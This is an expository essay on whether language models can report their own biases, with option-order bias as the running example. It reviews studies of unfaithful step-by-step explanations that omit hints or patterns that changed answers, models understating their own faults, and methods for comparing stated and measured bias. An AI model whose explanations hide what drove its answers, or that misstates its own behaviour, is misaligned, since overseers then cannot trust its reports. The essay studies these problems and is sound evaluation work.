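In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues produced something similar in language models. They gave models several worked examples followed by a new question, and asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always "A". They then compared the models' answers with their answers when the examples had no such pattern.

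The models were GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long since replaced, and the questions came from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems chosen because earlier models had done poorly on them. When the cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The largest drop occurred when the user suggested an answer, and the always-A pattern reduced accuracy less. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the answers the cues pointed to, and only one mentioned the cue.

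The explanations also changed to fit the answers. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the pattern, GPT-3.5 reasoned that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer and answered that the sentence was plausible. With the pattern, and with "implausible" as option A, it reasoned that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. The explanation left out the pattern, even though the pattern had apparently changed the reason the model gave.

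The comparison with pattern-free prompts shows that the cue changed many answers, though the models may have picked up on either the letter or the position. Without that comparison, we couldn't tell whether the 425 explanations that don't mention the cue had left out something that influenced the answer.

### A cue that hardly changed the answers

*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the study in which no explanation mentioned position, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 100 medical exam questions. Three worked examples preceded each question, and in the two biased conditions the correct answer to every example was at position B. The correct answer to the test question was also at B in one of these conditions and at a different position in the other.

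If the models had learned to answer "B", their accuracy should have risen in the first condition and fallen in the second. Instead, in the first condition, accuracy didn't change for Claude and fell by 1 point for ChatGPT and 7 for Gemini. In the second, it rose by 4, 1 and 10 points, respectively. When the correct answer was not B, the models chose B on only 1% or 2% of the questions, and some of those choices may have been ordinary mistakes. So for each model, at most about 2% of the explanations could have omitted a cue that had led the model to choose B.

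The same team also tested a much more explicit cue on the same questions, ending the prompt with a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." The table compares the two cues when each pointed to a wrong answer.

| Model | Chose B after the B pattern | Chose the hinted option | Explanations that referred to the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 2% | 74% | almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2% | 80% | 51% |
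| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 85% | almost none |

The explanations' omissions are informative here because the hint changed most of the answers. Without hints, the three models had answered between 86% and 92% of these questions correctly in another of the team's experiments. Even if all their mistakes had happened to fall on the hinted option, the hint must have changed the answer on roughly two-thirds of the questions or more. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but that figure counts any explicit reference, which could include explanations that reject the hint.

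The team found these references with a program that searched for certain phrases, and they checked the program by hand on a sample. The program could have missed a subtle acknowledgement, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap between Claude and the other two.

The position pattern worked on GPT-3.5 but failed on these models, perhaps because newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant patterns. They could also already answer most of the medical questions correctly, and order has little influence when a model strongly prefers one option. The two studies used different questions as well as different models, so their results can't separate these explanations. A fairer comparison would repeat the always-A test on current models with questions that are hard for them.

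### Counting the omissions

A cue can have a clear effect without affecting every answer, as in Nisbett and Wilson's study of word associations. Students memorized pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" might be more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target answer rose from 10% to 20%.

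So of every 20 students who learned a cue and gave the target answer, about 10 would have given it anyway. Those students were right not to mention the cue. To allow for this, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced:

awareness ratio = (students who report an influence) / (cued students who give the target − uncued students who give it)

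This assumes groups of equal size. The ratio ranged from 0% for some words to 244% for another, so far more people reported being influenced by that word than it can have influenced. An average near 100% would therefore prove little, since the people who report the influence may not be the people who were influenced.

The same correction matters for option order. About four in five of GPT-6 Luna's disagreements between two orders would have appeared without any reordering, based on figures from Ok and colleagues. If a tester found no mention of order in the explanations for the changed answers and called every one an omission, most of those verdicts would have little basis. Running each question many times in each order would show which questions order affects, and only the explanations for those questions are worth searching for mentions of order.

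### A planted pattern is different from a standing bias

Turpin and colleagues planted a pattern in the prompt. A standing option-order bias, which the flip rate measures, can appear even when the prompt contains no examples.

A model could report the planted pattern from the prompt alone. If the answer to every example was A, a person reading the same page could point that out without knowing anything about the model. A standing bias can't be read from any single prompt, and during an ordinary conversation the model has no record of how it answered reordered questions. A model might therefore mention planted patterns every time and still be unable to report its standing bias. A model could also have learned from published test results that it favors the first option, yet never mention a pattern in its examples.

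Following a planted pattern can also be reasonable. Worked examples show the model what is expected, and if the answer is "A" every time, that might be part of the task. This reasoning does not justify a preference for the first option in a freshly shuffled list.

If GPT-3.5 already favored some letters, that preference could add to the effect of the always-A pattern. It would be present with or without the pattern, so comparing the two versions of the prompt mostly removes it and leaves the pattern's effect. Because this comparison provides almost no information about the size of the standing bias, Turpin and colleagues' accuracy figures can't be used to check a model's general statement about its own bias.

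The position effect in the stocking study is closer to a standing bias, because nobody had trained the shoppers to expect the best pair on the right. But each shopper chose only once, so the study measured a tendency of the group, not of any one shopper.

### Leaving out a cause and denying it

When Nisbett and Wilson asked the shoppers why they had chosen an item, the shoppers didn't mention its position, and when asked directly whether position had affected their choice, they denied it. In the experiments with language models, Turpin and colleagues and the medical team examined what the models wrote while answering, but didn't ask the models whether the position of the earlier answers had affected their choices.

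Explanations always omit most of the causes of a choice, and this doesn't necessarily make them false. If someone asks why the passport should go in the hand luggage, "because it stays within reach" is a sensible answer, and most people would be puzzled if it also mentioned the order of the options. The omission becomes serious when the missing cause changed the choice and the reader needed to know about it, as a patient would if an assistant's medical advice simply repeated a hint in the prompt.

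The statement "The order of the options had no effect on my answer" is false if the answer depends on the order, however sensible the rest of the explanation is. Such a denial therefore counts as a stated bias of zero. Explanations that never mention order contain no claim about its effect, so even a thousand of them can't be recorded that way.

Asking directly is also a problem because it suggests a possible cause to someone who hadn't thought of it, and the exact wording of the question can change the reply. In the word-association study, almost no students mentioned the memorized pairs when explaining their answers, but when the experimenter suggested that the pairs had an effect, about a third said they probably had. Some may have recognized a real influence, and others may just have found the suggestion plausible.

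An older experiment by Maier, described by Nisbett and Wilson, gives a reason to suspect the second. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most solved the problem soon after Maier set one of the cords swinging, as if by accident, but when he pressed them afterward, slightly less than a third said that this had helped. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

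## How the wording of the question changes the report

When a tester asks a model directly about an influence on its answer, changing one or two words of the question can reverse the reply. The clearest demonstration involves misleading numbers rather than option order. In *The Self-Report Inversion*, Abdul Abdi (2026) asked two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate 30 quantities. Each prompt included an anchor, a figure about three times too high or too low that might pull the estimate toward it. One prompt began "Some sources estimate the population of Senegal at 54 million", though the true figure is about 18 million.

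Abdi told the models to list anything in the prompt that "could bias" their estimate, either before or after giving it. They named the anchor in 100% of trials when asked before the estimate and 99% when asked after. Abdi then repeated the experiment but asked only for things that had "actually changed" the estimate, compared with what the model would have answered without them. The models named the anchor in 8.9% of trials when asked before the estimate and 5.0% when asked after.

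Abdi had also asked for the estimates without an anchor, and the comparison shows that the anchor moved the typical estimate by at least 15% in only 8 of the 60 combinations of question and model. With the "could" wording, the models named the anchor just as reliably in the other 52. These answers were correct, because a misleading figure could bias an estimate even if it didn't bias this one, but they don't show whether it did. The models seem to have answered by recognizing a well-known source of bias in the prompt. When Abdi replaced the anchor with the irrelevant line "Survey item 47 of 50", they listed it in only 24% of trials before the estimate and 32% after.

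A model that was trained on text about option-order bias could answer "yes" to "could the order of the options bias your answer?" regardless of how often its own answers change when the options are reordered.

### Does "actually changed" work better?

Replies to the "actually changed" wording were somewhat related to the anchor's effect. Abdi divided the 360 trials with this wording by whether the estimate had moved toward the anchor by at least 15%.

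| Estimate in that trial | Trials | Model named the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Moved toward the anchor | 24 | 10 (41.7%) |
| Did not move | 336 | 15 (4.5%) |

The models were about nine times as likely to name the anchor when their estimate had moved. They still didn't name it in 14 of those 24 cases, and in 15 of the 25 cases where they did, the estimate hadn't moved by that much.

There are reasons to treat even this result with caution. In seven of the eight combinations where the anchor had an effect, the model's typical estimate was exactly the anchor, apparently because the model repeated the figure that the question attributed to "some sources". Anyone who sees 54 million in both the question and the answer can guess where the answer came from, so a model could report this influence without any special knowledge of itself. Abdi argues that examining individual trials avoids this problem,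 but trials in which the model copied the anchor also count as trials in which the estimate moved. The 24 trials can also include several from the same question and model, which makes them weaker evidence than 24 separate cases.

The scoring changed along with the wording. With "could", a reply counted if it named the anchor as a possible influence, but with "actually changed", it had to say that the anchor had changed the estimate. Abdi rescored 60 of the later replies by the earlier rule, and between 42% and 79% of them counted, depending on the group. So the wording changed what the models wrote, but much of the drop from nearly 100% to 5–9% came from the stricter rule. Under the earlier rule, the models named the anchor slightly more often where it had no effect than where it had one.

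Abdi published the experiment on a personal website with verdicts from four "reviewers", all instances of Claude Opus. One of them suggested the trial-by-trial analysis after the data were collected. The finding about "could" is convincing because it hardly depends on these details. The finding about "actually changed" needs a larger replication, with more effective anchors and models from other companies.

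An anchor attributed to a source may also be reasonable evidence. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes how to separate anchoring bias from reasonable use of evidence by attributing the same number to a reliable source in one prompt and to a random generator in another. This problem doesn't arise with shuffled options.

Abdi's experiment also shows that asking about a bias can change it. When the model wasn't asked to list influences, the anchor moved its estimates by 10.4% on average. The effect fell to 5.4% when the model listed influences first and to 3.5% when it listed them afterward, presumably because the request was already in the prompt when the model made its estimate. An audit of option order should therefore measure the flip rate in conversations that don't mention bias.

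### Questions that suggest their answer

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) found a similarly large effect of wording in 11 models from several companies. Mehta added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a user who is usually right thinks the answer is B. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. In their step-by-step reasoning, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, and GPT-5.2 did so in only 2%. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and been influenced by them, 99.4% of the replies acknowledged the hint.

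The follow-up can't establish Mehta's conclusion that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them, because it combines two questions. A model can confirm that a hint is there by rereading the prompt, so its "yes" doesn't show that the hint influenced the answer or that the model deliberately left the hint out of its report. The question "Did you notice the order of the options, and did it influence you?" would have the same flaw.

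In another condition, Mehta told the models to check for hints before answering. Every response to a question with a hint then mentioned one, but so did 68.2% of responses to questions without a hint. Some of these may not be real false alarms, because Mehta detected mentions with a list of phrases that included "hint" and "notice", and a reply such as "I notice no hints" could have counted. Still, a test that only includes questions with a hint can't distinguish a model that detects hints from one that always reports them. For option order, the equivalent safeguard is to include questions on which the model gives the same answer in every order.

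The subject of the question also matters. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no correlation between predicted and measured behavior when they asked models directly about themselves (0.04), and a slightly higher one when they asked about a generic subject (0.16) or had the model compare two situations (0.22). *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examines how such differences arise during training by comparing how often a model denied a statement about itself under five framings of the question. In the open model OLMo, the denial rates differed by 0.4 percentage points before training and by 43.2 points after training on four trillion tokens of text.

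### Predicting an answer in another order

People's answers to a survey question can depend on what they were asked just before. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. For Clinton, 50% said yes when he came first and 57% when he came after Gore. For Gore, 68% said yes when he came first and 60% when he came after Clinton. This is an effect of question order, not option order, but a tester can ask a model to predict either.

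The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, tested this kind of prediction on ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3. He first asked each model for its favorite animal in ten separate conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok said "octopus" every time, and Gemini said it seven times. Octopus was also the most common answer in a larger count he cites, Sean Harrington's *AI loves octopuses*, but it made up only 37% of 2,486 responses from 22 models.

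Schwitzgebel then began 12 new conversations, three per model, by asking for the model's second-favorite animal. The models again answered "octopus" in 11 of them. When he then asked for their favorite, they mostly chose crows or ravens. In the ten conversations where the model had named octopus as its second favorite and another animal as its favorite, he asked whether it would have chosen octopus if he had asked for its favorite first. Every model said no or probably not, although the models had nearly always chosen octopus when he did ask for their favorite first.

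Schwitzgebel also asked, "What percent of the time would you answer octopus as your favorite animal?" ChatGPT and Grok answered zero or near zero, Claude's answers ranged from 2% to 25%, and Gemini answered 0% once and 30% once. He counts all of these as wrong. That is fair if the question is about being asked for a favorite animal first, but the wording doesn't specify this. When conversations began with the second-favorite animal, the models named octopus as their favorite in only 2 of 12, so a low percentage would be roughly right for those conversations. The earlier question explicitly specified being asked for the favorite first, and the models' answers to it were plainly wrong.

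The setup may have encouraged the error, because a model that has just ranked crows above octopuses would contradict itself by saying it would normally choose the octopus. Asking for the prediction in a new conversation would remove this problem, but Schwitzgebel didn't report trying it. The test was also small, and he deleted the conversations, so nobody can recheck how he classified the replies. He did see the same pattern when he asked ChatGPT and Grok about ice cream flavors.

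He deliberately chose a question without a correct answer. A model that knows Paris is the capital of France can predict that it would say "Paris" in any context, without knowing how context affects it. It could likewise predict its answers to easy multiple-choice questions under any option order, so a test of self-prediction needs hard questions or questions of taste.

Schwitzgebel also raises the difficulty of what "you" refers to. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that the thing a user talks to is best seen as the conversation thread. On that view, a thread that started with second favorites might really like crows best. Schwitzgebel replies that an accurate answer would then have been that a different thread would have existed and liked octopuses best. A tester can avoid the issue by asking what "this model, in a new conversation" would choose.

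### Four questions about option order

These experiments suggest at least four questions that a tester might ask about option order, each with its own measurement.

| Question to the model | Measurement to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Could the order of the options affect an answer to this question? | Whether any order changes the answer, in this model or in similar ones |
| Did the order affect the answer you just gave? | How often the model gives that answer in the order it saw, and how often in the other orders |
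| Would your answer change if the options were reversed? | Repeated runs with the options reversed, set against repeated runs in the original order |
| On what percentage of questions like these does reordering change your answer? | The flip rate on a sample of such questions |

The first is the least useful, since "yes" is right for almost any question on which some model is unsure.

The second and third wordings sound alike but can have different correct answers. Suppose a model answers the passport question with the coat pocket whenever that option is listed first, and with hand luggage otherwise. Given the order hand luggage, seat pocket, coat pocket, checked suitcase, it picks hand luggage. Reversing the list puts the checked suitcase first, so the model would still pick hand luggage, and "no, reversing wouldn't change it" is correct. But it would have picked the coat pocket if that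 had been listed first, so "no, the order didn't matter" is false.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, show how to check the third kind. They asked models questions such as "If the hint were removed from the prompt, would your answer change?" and then ran the edited prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters, so "yes" was the correct prediction. In their main dataset, they counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changed the rate by at most 15. They left out the cases in between. A tester who applied this rule to option order would use only questions on which reversing the options clearly does or clearly doesn't change the answer, and would avoid marking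 a model wrong because of one unlucky run.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) uses a stricter version in which the model must also say what its new answer would be. This makes lucky guesses less likely. A model that always says "it would change" might often be right on questions chosen because they are sensitive to order, but it would still have to name the option it would switch to.

For the fourth question, the wording has to specify which orders count. GPT-6 Luna, for example, had a much higher rate of changed answers across four orders than between two. A clear wording would be: "Imagine 100 four-option questions like this one, each asked once in every one of four rotated orders. On how many would the content of your answer differ at least once?" The tester should also supply a few sample questions to show what kind of question is meant.

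### Testing the questionnaire itself

A model's report of its own option-order bias can be as unstable as the behavior it describes. Personality tests have already shown that language models' self-reports can change with the wording of the prompt. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) asked the same test questions with three equivalent prompts and got significantly different personality scores from the same model.

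*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) turns this into a number:

sensitivity = 1 − (questions answered the same way in every version) / (all questions)

If a model answers 14 of 20 questions the same way under three prompts, its sensitivity is 0.3. The same study applies this measure to paraphrases and to the order of the response options. For option order, the measure is the flip rate of the questionnaire.

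A paraphrase of the question has to keep its meaning, and Abdi's experiment gives good reason not to swap "could" for "did". It also helps to ask the reverse question. A model that reports that reordering the options changes its choice on 10% of questions should also report that its choice stays the same on 90%. If it gives 10% for both, it may just be repeating a number that sounds plausible.

Repeating the identical question shows how much the report varies by chance. When Schwitzgebel repeatedly asked Claude about the octopus, its estimates ranged from 2% to 25%, and any one of them alone would have looked like a definite opinion. Ten or twenty answers from separate conversations give a typical value and a spread. A difference between two models' stated biases means little if it is smaller than that spread.

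Each question should be asked in a new conversation because a model's earlier answers become part of its next prompt. *CAPE* (2025) compares personality questions asked in isolation with questions asked after the earlier answers. Keeping the conversation may be more realistic, but an earlier answer such as "order doesn't affect me" may make later answers more likely to agree with it. When a question is about a particular answer, the model needs to see that answer. The tester can then use a separate copy of the conversation for each question, so that no reply influences the next.

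### When the self-report is multiple choice

Many questionnaires ask respondents to choose from a scale, such as "never, rarely, sometimes, often, always", and the order of that scale can affect the answer. Kang cites a study by Rupprecht and colleagues in which 18 models answered items from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Almost all of the models favored the later options.

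In an extreme example, *LMLPA* (2024) asked GPT-4-Turbo how often it produced text that might seem disrespectful or dismissive. The model chose "never" when the frequency words were listed in one order and "always" when the order was reversed. The researchers set both answers to 5, the value for "always", before calculating how well the two sets of answers agreed, which removed the contradiction from their statistic.

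*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) measured the same problem over a whole survey. Reversing the response scale moved the average answers of systems built on the small model Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. To counter this, the paper reversed the scale for half of the samples and converted those answers back. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) likewise uses two versions of each questionnaire with the options in opposite orders. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can automate these checks by reversing the response options, shuffling the questions, removing a "don't know" option, or adding or removing a middle category.

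Averaging a model's self-ratings over both orders of the rating scale can hide its bias. Suppose a model always picks the first option and is asked how strongly order affects its choices, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). It answers 1 when the scale runs upward and 5 when the scale is reversed. The average of 3 suggests moderate bias, but the model's bias is as strong as it could be, and both answers reflect only which option came first. A tester should therefore check how far the two answers differ before averaging them. In this example, the difference is a better measure of the bias than either answer.

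Recording the probability of "yes" instead of the chosen answer doesn't necessarily give a finer measure, and a 99% probability of "yes" isn't a report of 99% bias. In Kang's pilot with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, these probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and swapping the labels that stood for "yes" and "no" changed several of the results.

### What a number measures

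Asking for a number avoids a list of options, but the number may not describe what the question asked about. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi tested this in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each state they built a probe, which measures how strongly a given pattern is present in the model's internal activity. In 100 conversations per model, they asked after every reply for a rating from 0 to 9, such as how happy the model was right then. They left each question and rating out of the rest of the conversation.

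The ratings were only weakly related to the probe readings from before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive link, those readings explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while readings from just after the question explained 13.6%. Asking the question shifted the readings substantially, and asking about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. Artificially strengthening or weakening the internal pattern changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But a rating was linked more closely to its own state than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32. Larger models did no better on either point.

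These results are limited because Martorell and Bianchi used one wording per state and didn't let the models reason first. A probe reading taken as the model answers may also partly reflect the number it is about to give.

A question in one conversation can shift a model's momentary state, but it can't shift option-order bias in all the others, because that bias is a lasting tendency. The lack of specificity is more worrying here, because ratings of different states tended to rise and fall together although the probe readings did not. If a model's ratings of its own biases do the same, a high rating for option order may only reflect a habit of giving high ratings.

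A rating from 0 to 9 also doesn't correspond to any agreed level of behavior. If a model changes its answer on 20% of questions, nobody can say whether a rating of "6" is too high. A percentage is better for comparing with a flip rate because we can calculate how far it is too high or too low.

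## Comparing stated and measured bias across models

A tester who has a flip rate and a stated percentage for each of several models can check whether the models that state more bias have more, and whether the stated percentages are accurate. No published study appears to have checked either for option-order bias, though some have done part of the work. *PerSo* (2026), which examines how models handle persuasion, measured how often 15 models chose the first of two options. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), three models compared pairs of outputs, analyzed their own verdicts for bias, and then reconsidered them. The score for position bias was the share of verdicts that stayed the same in both orders. This score shows whether reconsidering helped, but a model could improve without having described its bias correctly.

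The best evidence from a whole panel of models therefore concerns other behavior.

### Twenty-five models describe themselves

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 300 questionnaire items to models from 17 developers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and 60 were short scenarios with four possible responses. Each model answered every item 30 times in separate conversations.

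Earlier studies had mostly used personality tests written for people. When a model's answers failed to predict its behavior, the reason could have been that human traits such as extraversion don't describe models well. Contreras avoided this by writing items about things on which models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. A statistical method that groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together then reduced 100 of the statements to five traits:

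- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution, and refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (original and opinionated answers)
- verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help)

To measure behavior, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday prompts five times, collecting 2,500 responses. Three language models rated all 2,500 on the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

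People often disagreed about a single response, so the average human rating of a model is noisy, and even a perfect self-report couldn't match it exactly. The highest correlation a perfect self-report could reach is the noise ceiling:

ceiling = √(reliability of the self-report × reliability of the ratings)

Reliability here means how well two halves of the same data agree. For verbosity, reliability was 0.994 for the self-reports and only 0.31 for the human ratings, which gives a ceiling of about 0.56. The table lists the results, with the other ceilings calculated the same way from the published reliabilities.

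| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | 95% interval | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Mean | 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.18 | |

The interval for the mean rules out even a moderate average link between self-reports and ratings, and without verbosity the mean would be 0.01. Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness. Human ratings were most reliable for this trait, and the language models that rated the responses broadly agreed with them (0.63), so the 25 models did differ in how cautious they were, but their self-reports didn't reflect this. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost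 two standard deviations above average.

These self-reports were stable across runs. Each model's trait scores from the first 15 runs agreed almost perfectly with those from the last 15 (at least 0.965 for every trait). A model could likewise give a stable but wrong answer about its option-order bias.

The results for single traits are much less certain than the mean. For verbosity, the interval includes no correlation and a strong one. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40.

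### Wordy, but in what sense?

Self-reports came near their ceiling only on verbosity, where they reached 71% of it. But self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12, interval −0.23 to 0.47). Human ratings of verbosity did track word counts (0.44), so the differences in length were noticeable. Self-reported verbosity better predicted how often a model offered further help without being asked (0.35, interval 0.01 to 0.64).

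Contreras concludes that the self-reports track how much unrequested material people see in a response, not its length. This makes sense because the questionnaire covered extra context, disclaimers and offers but not word count, and even a short answer can contain two unrequested disclaimers. The study therefore doesn't show whether models could state their average answer length if asked. Because it used ratings from 1 to 5, it also can't show whether models overstate or understate their verbosity.

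The 60 scenarios and the rated statements were both used to rank the models on the same underlying tendencies, but the two rankings were unrelated (average correlation −0.07). A tester who asks about option order in only one format might therefore get a different ranking than they would with another format.

Contreras also compared self-reported responsiveness with language models' ratings. The correlation was 0.53 with those ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings, so someone who had used only language models as raters would have thought the self-reports fairly good. Option-order bias avoids this problem because a short program can measure it without raters, by counting how often the chosen content changes when the options are reordered.

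Option-order bias was not one of the five traits, but Contreras controlled for it by shuffling the four responses to each scenario on every run, and recorded the order. The resulting 1,800 answers per model should be enough to estimate how strongly each model favors each position. If the released data include the recorded orders, measured bias could be calculated from them, and comparing it with stated bias would only require asking the same 25 models about their option-order bias.

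### Would a narrower question work better?

Option-order bias is more specific than the behavior covered by a self-report such as "I tend to be cautious," and a more specific question might get a more accurate answer.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires and tasks that measured behavior such as risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that human studies predict, compared with 50% expected by chance.

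In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, asked 11 models narrower questions about what they were about to do, such as how carefully they intended to play a card game. Across tasks on risk-taking, honesty about confidence, and giving in to other people's opinions, the models' answers correlated 0.40 with their behavior, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the best general personality traits.

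That result holds when the question and the task are in the same conversation, where the model can read its own earlier answer. In separate conversations, the link between stated and measured behavior collapsed when the behavior was giving in to opinions. The link remained stronger for behavior that stayed the same across conversations. Option-order bias may be similarly stable, which is mildly encouraging for the accuracy of self-reports.

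However, in a test of implicit stereotypes, one of the stable behaviors, models gave more stereotyped answers when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias (the correlation within a conversation was −0.59). Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory, since people sometimes show the same reversal, but anyone who took the reports at face value would have expected less stereotyped answers.

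Each of these correlations also compares a single model with itself under about 54 combinations of settings, such as different system prompts, so it doesn't show whether stated bias ranks different models correctly. Suppose model X states flip rates of 2% and 4% under two prompts, and its measured rates are 30% and 40%. Model Y states 10% and 12%, and its measured rates are 5% and 8%. Each model's stated rate rises with its measured rate, but Y states higher rates than X even though it is less biased.

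Self-reports can be inaccurate even when the question matches the behavior. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire statements into more than 2,000 situations in which a user asks for advice, so that the self-report and the behavior covered the same ground. In a different panel of 25 models, the self-reports were still poor predictors of behavior. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended impulsive actions.

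### An invented test on eight models

In a hypothetical comparison, a tester gives eight models, A to H, the same 100 four-option questions in four rotated orders and records each model's flip rate. In new conversations that include a few sample questions, the tester then asks each model how many of 100 such questions it would flip on, and uses its typical reply as the stated rate.

Spearman's rho, a rank correlation, compares only the order of the models in the two columns. The tester ranks the models from lowest to highest on each measure, then takes the difference d between each model's two ranks.

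| Model | Measured flip rate (%) | Stated flip rate (%) | Measured rank | Stated rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 11 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| D | 15 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 22 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| F | 28 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| G | 35 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| H | 46 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 50. For n models,

rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 50 / (8 × 63) = 1 − 300/504 = 0.40

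A rho of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both measures, −1 means the orders are opposite, and values near 0 mean there is no consistent relation.

With only eight models, a rho of 0.40 is weak evidence. If the stated and measured orders were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still turn up about one time in three. To pass the usual two-sided 5% threshold, rho would have to reach about 0.74, which requires the squared rank differences to sum to 22 or less. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 0.9. The test therefore can't establish whether the models' reports are informative or worthless.

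### The right order and the right size

The stated rates average 6.25% and the measured rates 21%, so the models understate their bias by 14.75 points on average. Only model A overstates its bias, by 1 point, while model H understates its bias by 40 points.

Ignoring the direction of the errors, the models' stated biases differ from their measured biases by 15 points on average. Guessing 20% for every model would have given an average error of 11.75 points, so the models' reports are worse than a rough guess at estimating the size of the bias.

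Poor calibration matters less when the stated rates rank the models correctly. If every model stated a fifth of its measured rate, a tester could correct the reports by multiplying them by five. The average error would be zero if every model stated the average measured rate of 21%, but the statements wouldn't help a tester choose the least biased model. A tester should report the ranking accuracy, the average error and the individual errors, because an average near zero can hide large errors in opposite directions.

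In the example, the least biased models state their flip rates roughly correctly, while the most biased models are far off. The stated rates only range from 2% to 12%, so any model with a high flip rate has to understate it badly. The pattern would look much the same if the eight stated rates were randomly reassigned among the models, so it is little evidence that more biased models are worse at judging their own bias.

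Models have understated other kinds of behavior in real tests. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models directly about themselves, the models reported rates that were too low by 0.19 on average, and by 0.42 on PropensityBench, which tests for harmful behavior. Most of the understatement disappeared when the question was about a generic subject, which suggests that it came partly from how models answer questions about their own faults. Option-order bias is also a fault, if a milder one, so models may answer questions about it in the same way.

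### Answer length as a control property

The eight models might have done poorly because they can't quantify any of their own habits. To find out, the tester also asks them about a control property, average answer length in words, and measures it in the same way as the bias.

| Model | Measured length | Stated length | Measured rank | Stated rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
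| B | 210 | 200 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 110 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 260 | 220 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| E | 180 | 150 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| F | 310 | 300 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| G | 150 | 160 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| H | 240 | 250 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/504 = 0.93, well above the threshold. The stated word counts are also about right, averaging 186 compared with 195 measured. These models can evidently interpret a question about their typical behavior and produce a sensible number.

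It's tempting to conclude that self-report works for length and fails for option order, since one correlation passes the threshold and the other doesn't. But that conclusion depends on the difference between the two correlations, which needs its own test. The standard method first transforms each correlation so that its error is about the same size wherever it lies:

z = ½ × ln((1 + rho) / (1 − rho))

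- For option order, z is 0.43, and for length it is 1.65, a difference of 1.22.
- Each z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√5 = 0.45.
- If the two correlations are independent, their difference has a standard error of √(2/5) = 0.63.
- The difference is therefore 1.22 / 0.63, or about 1.9 standard errors.

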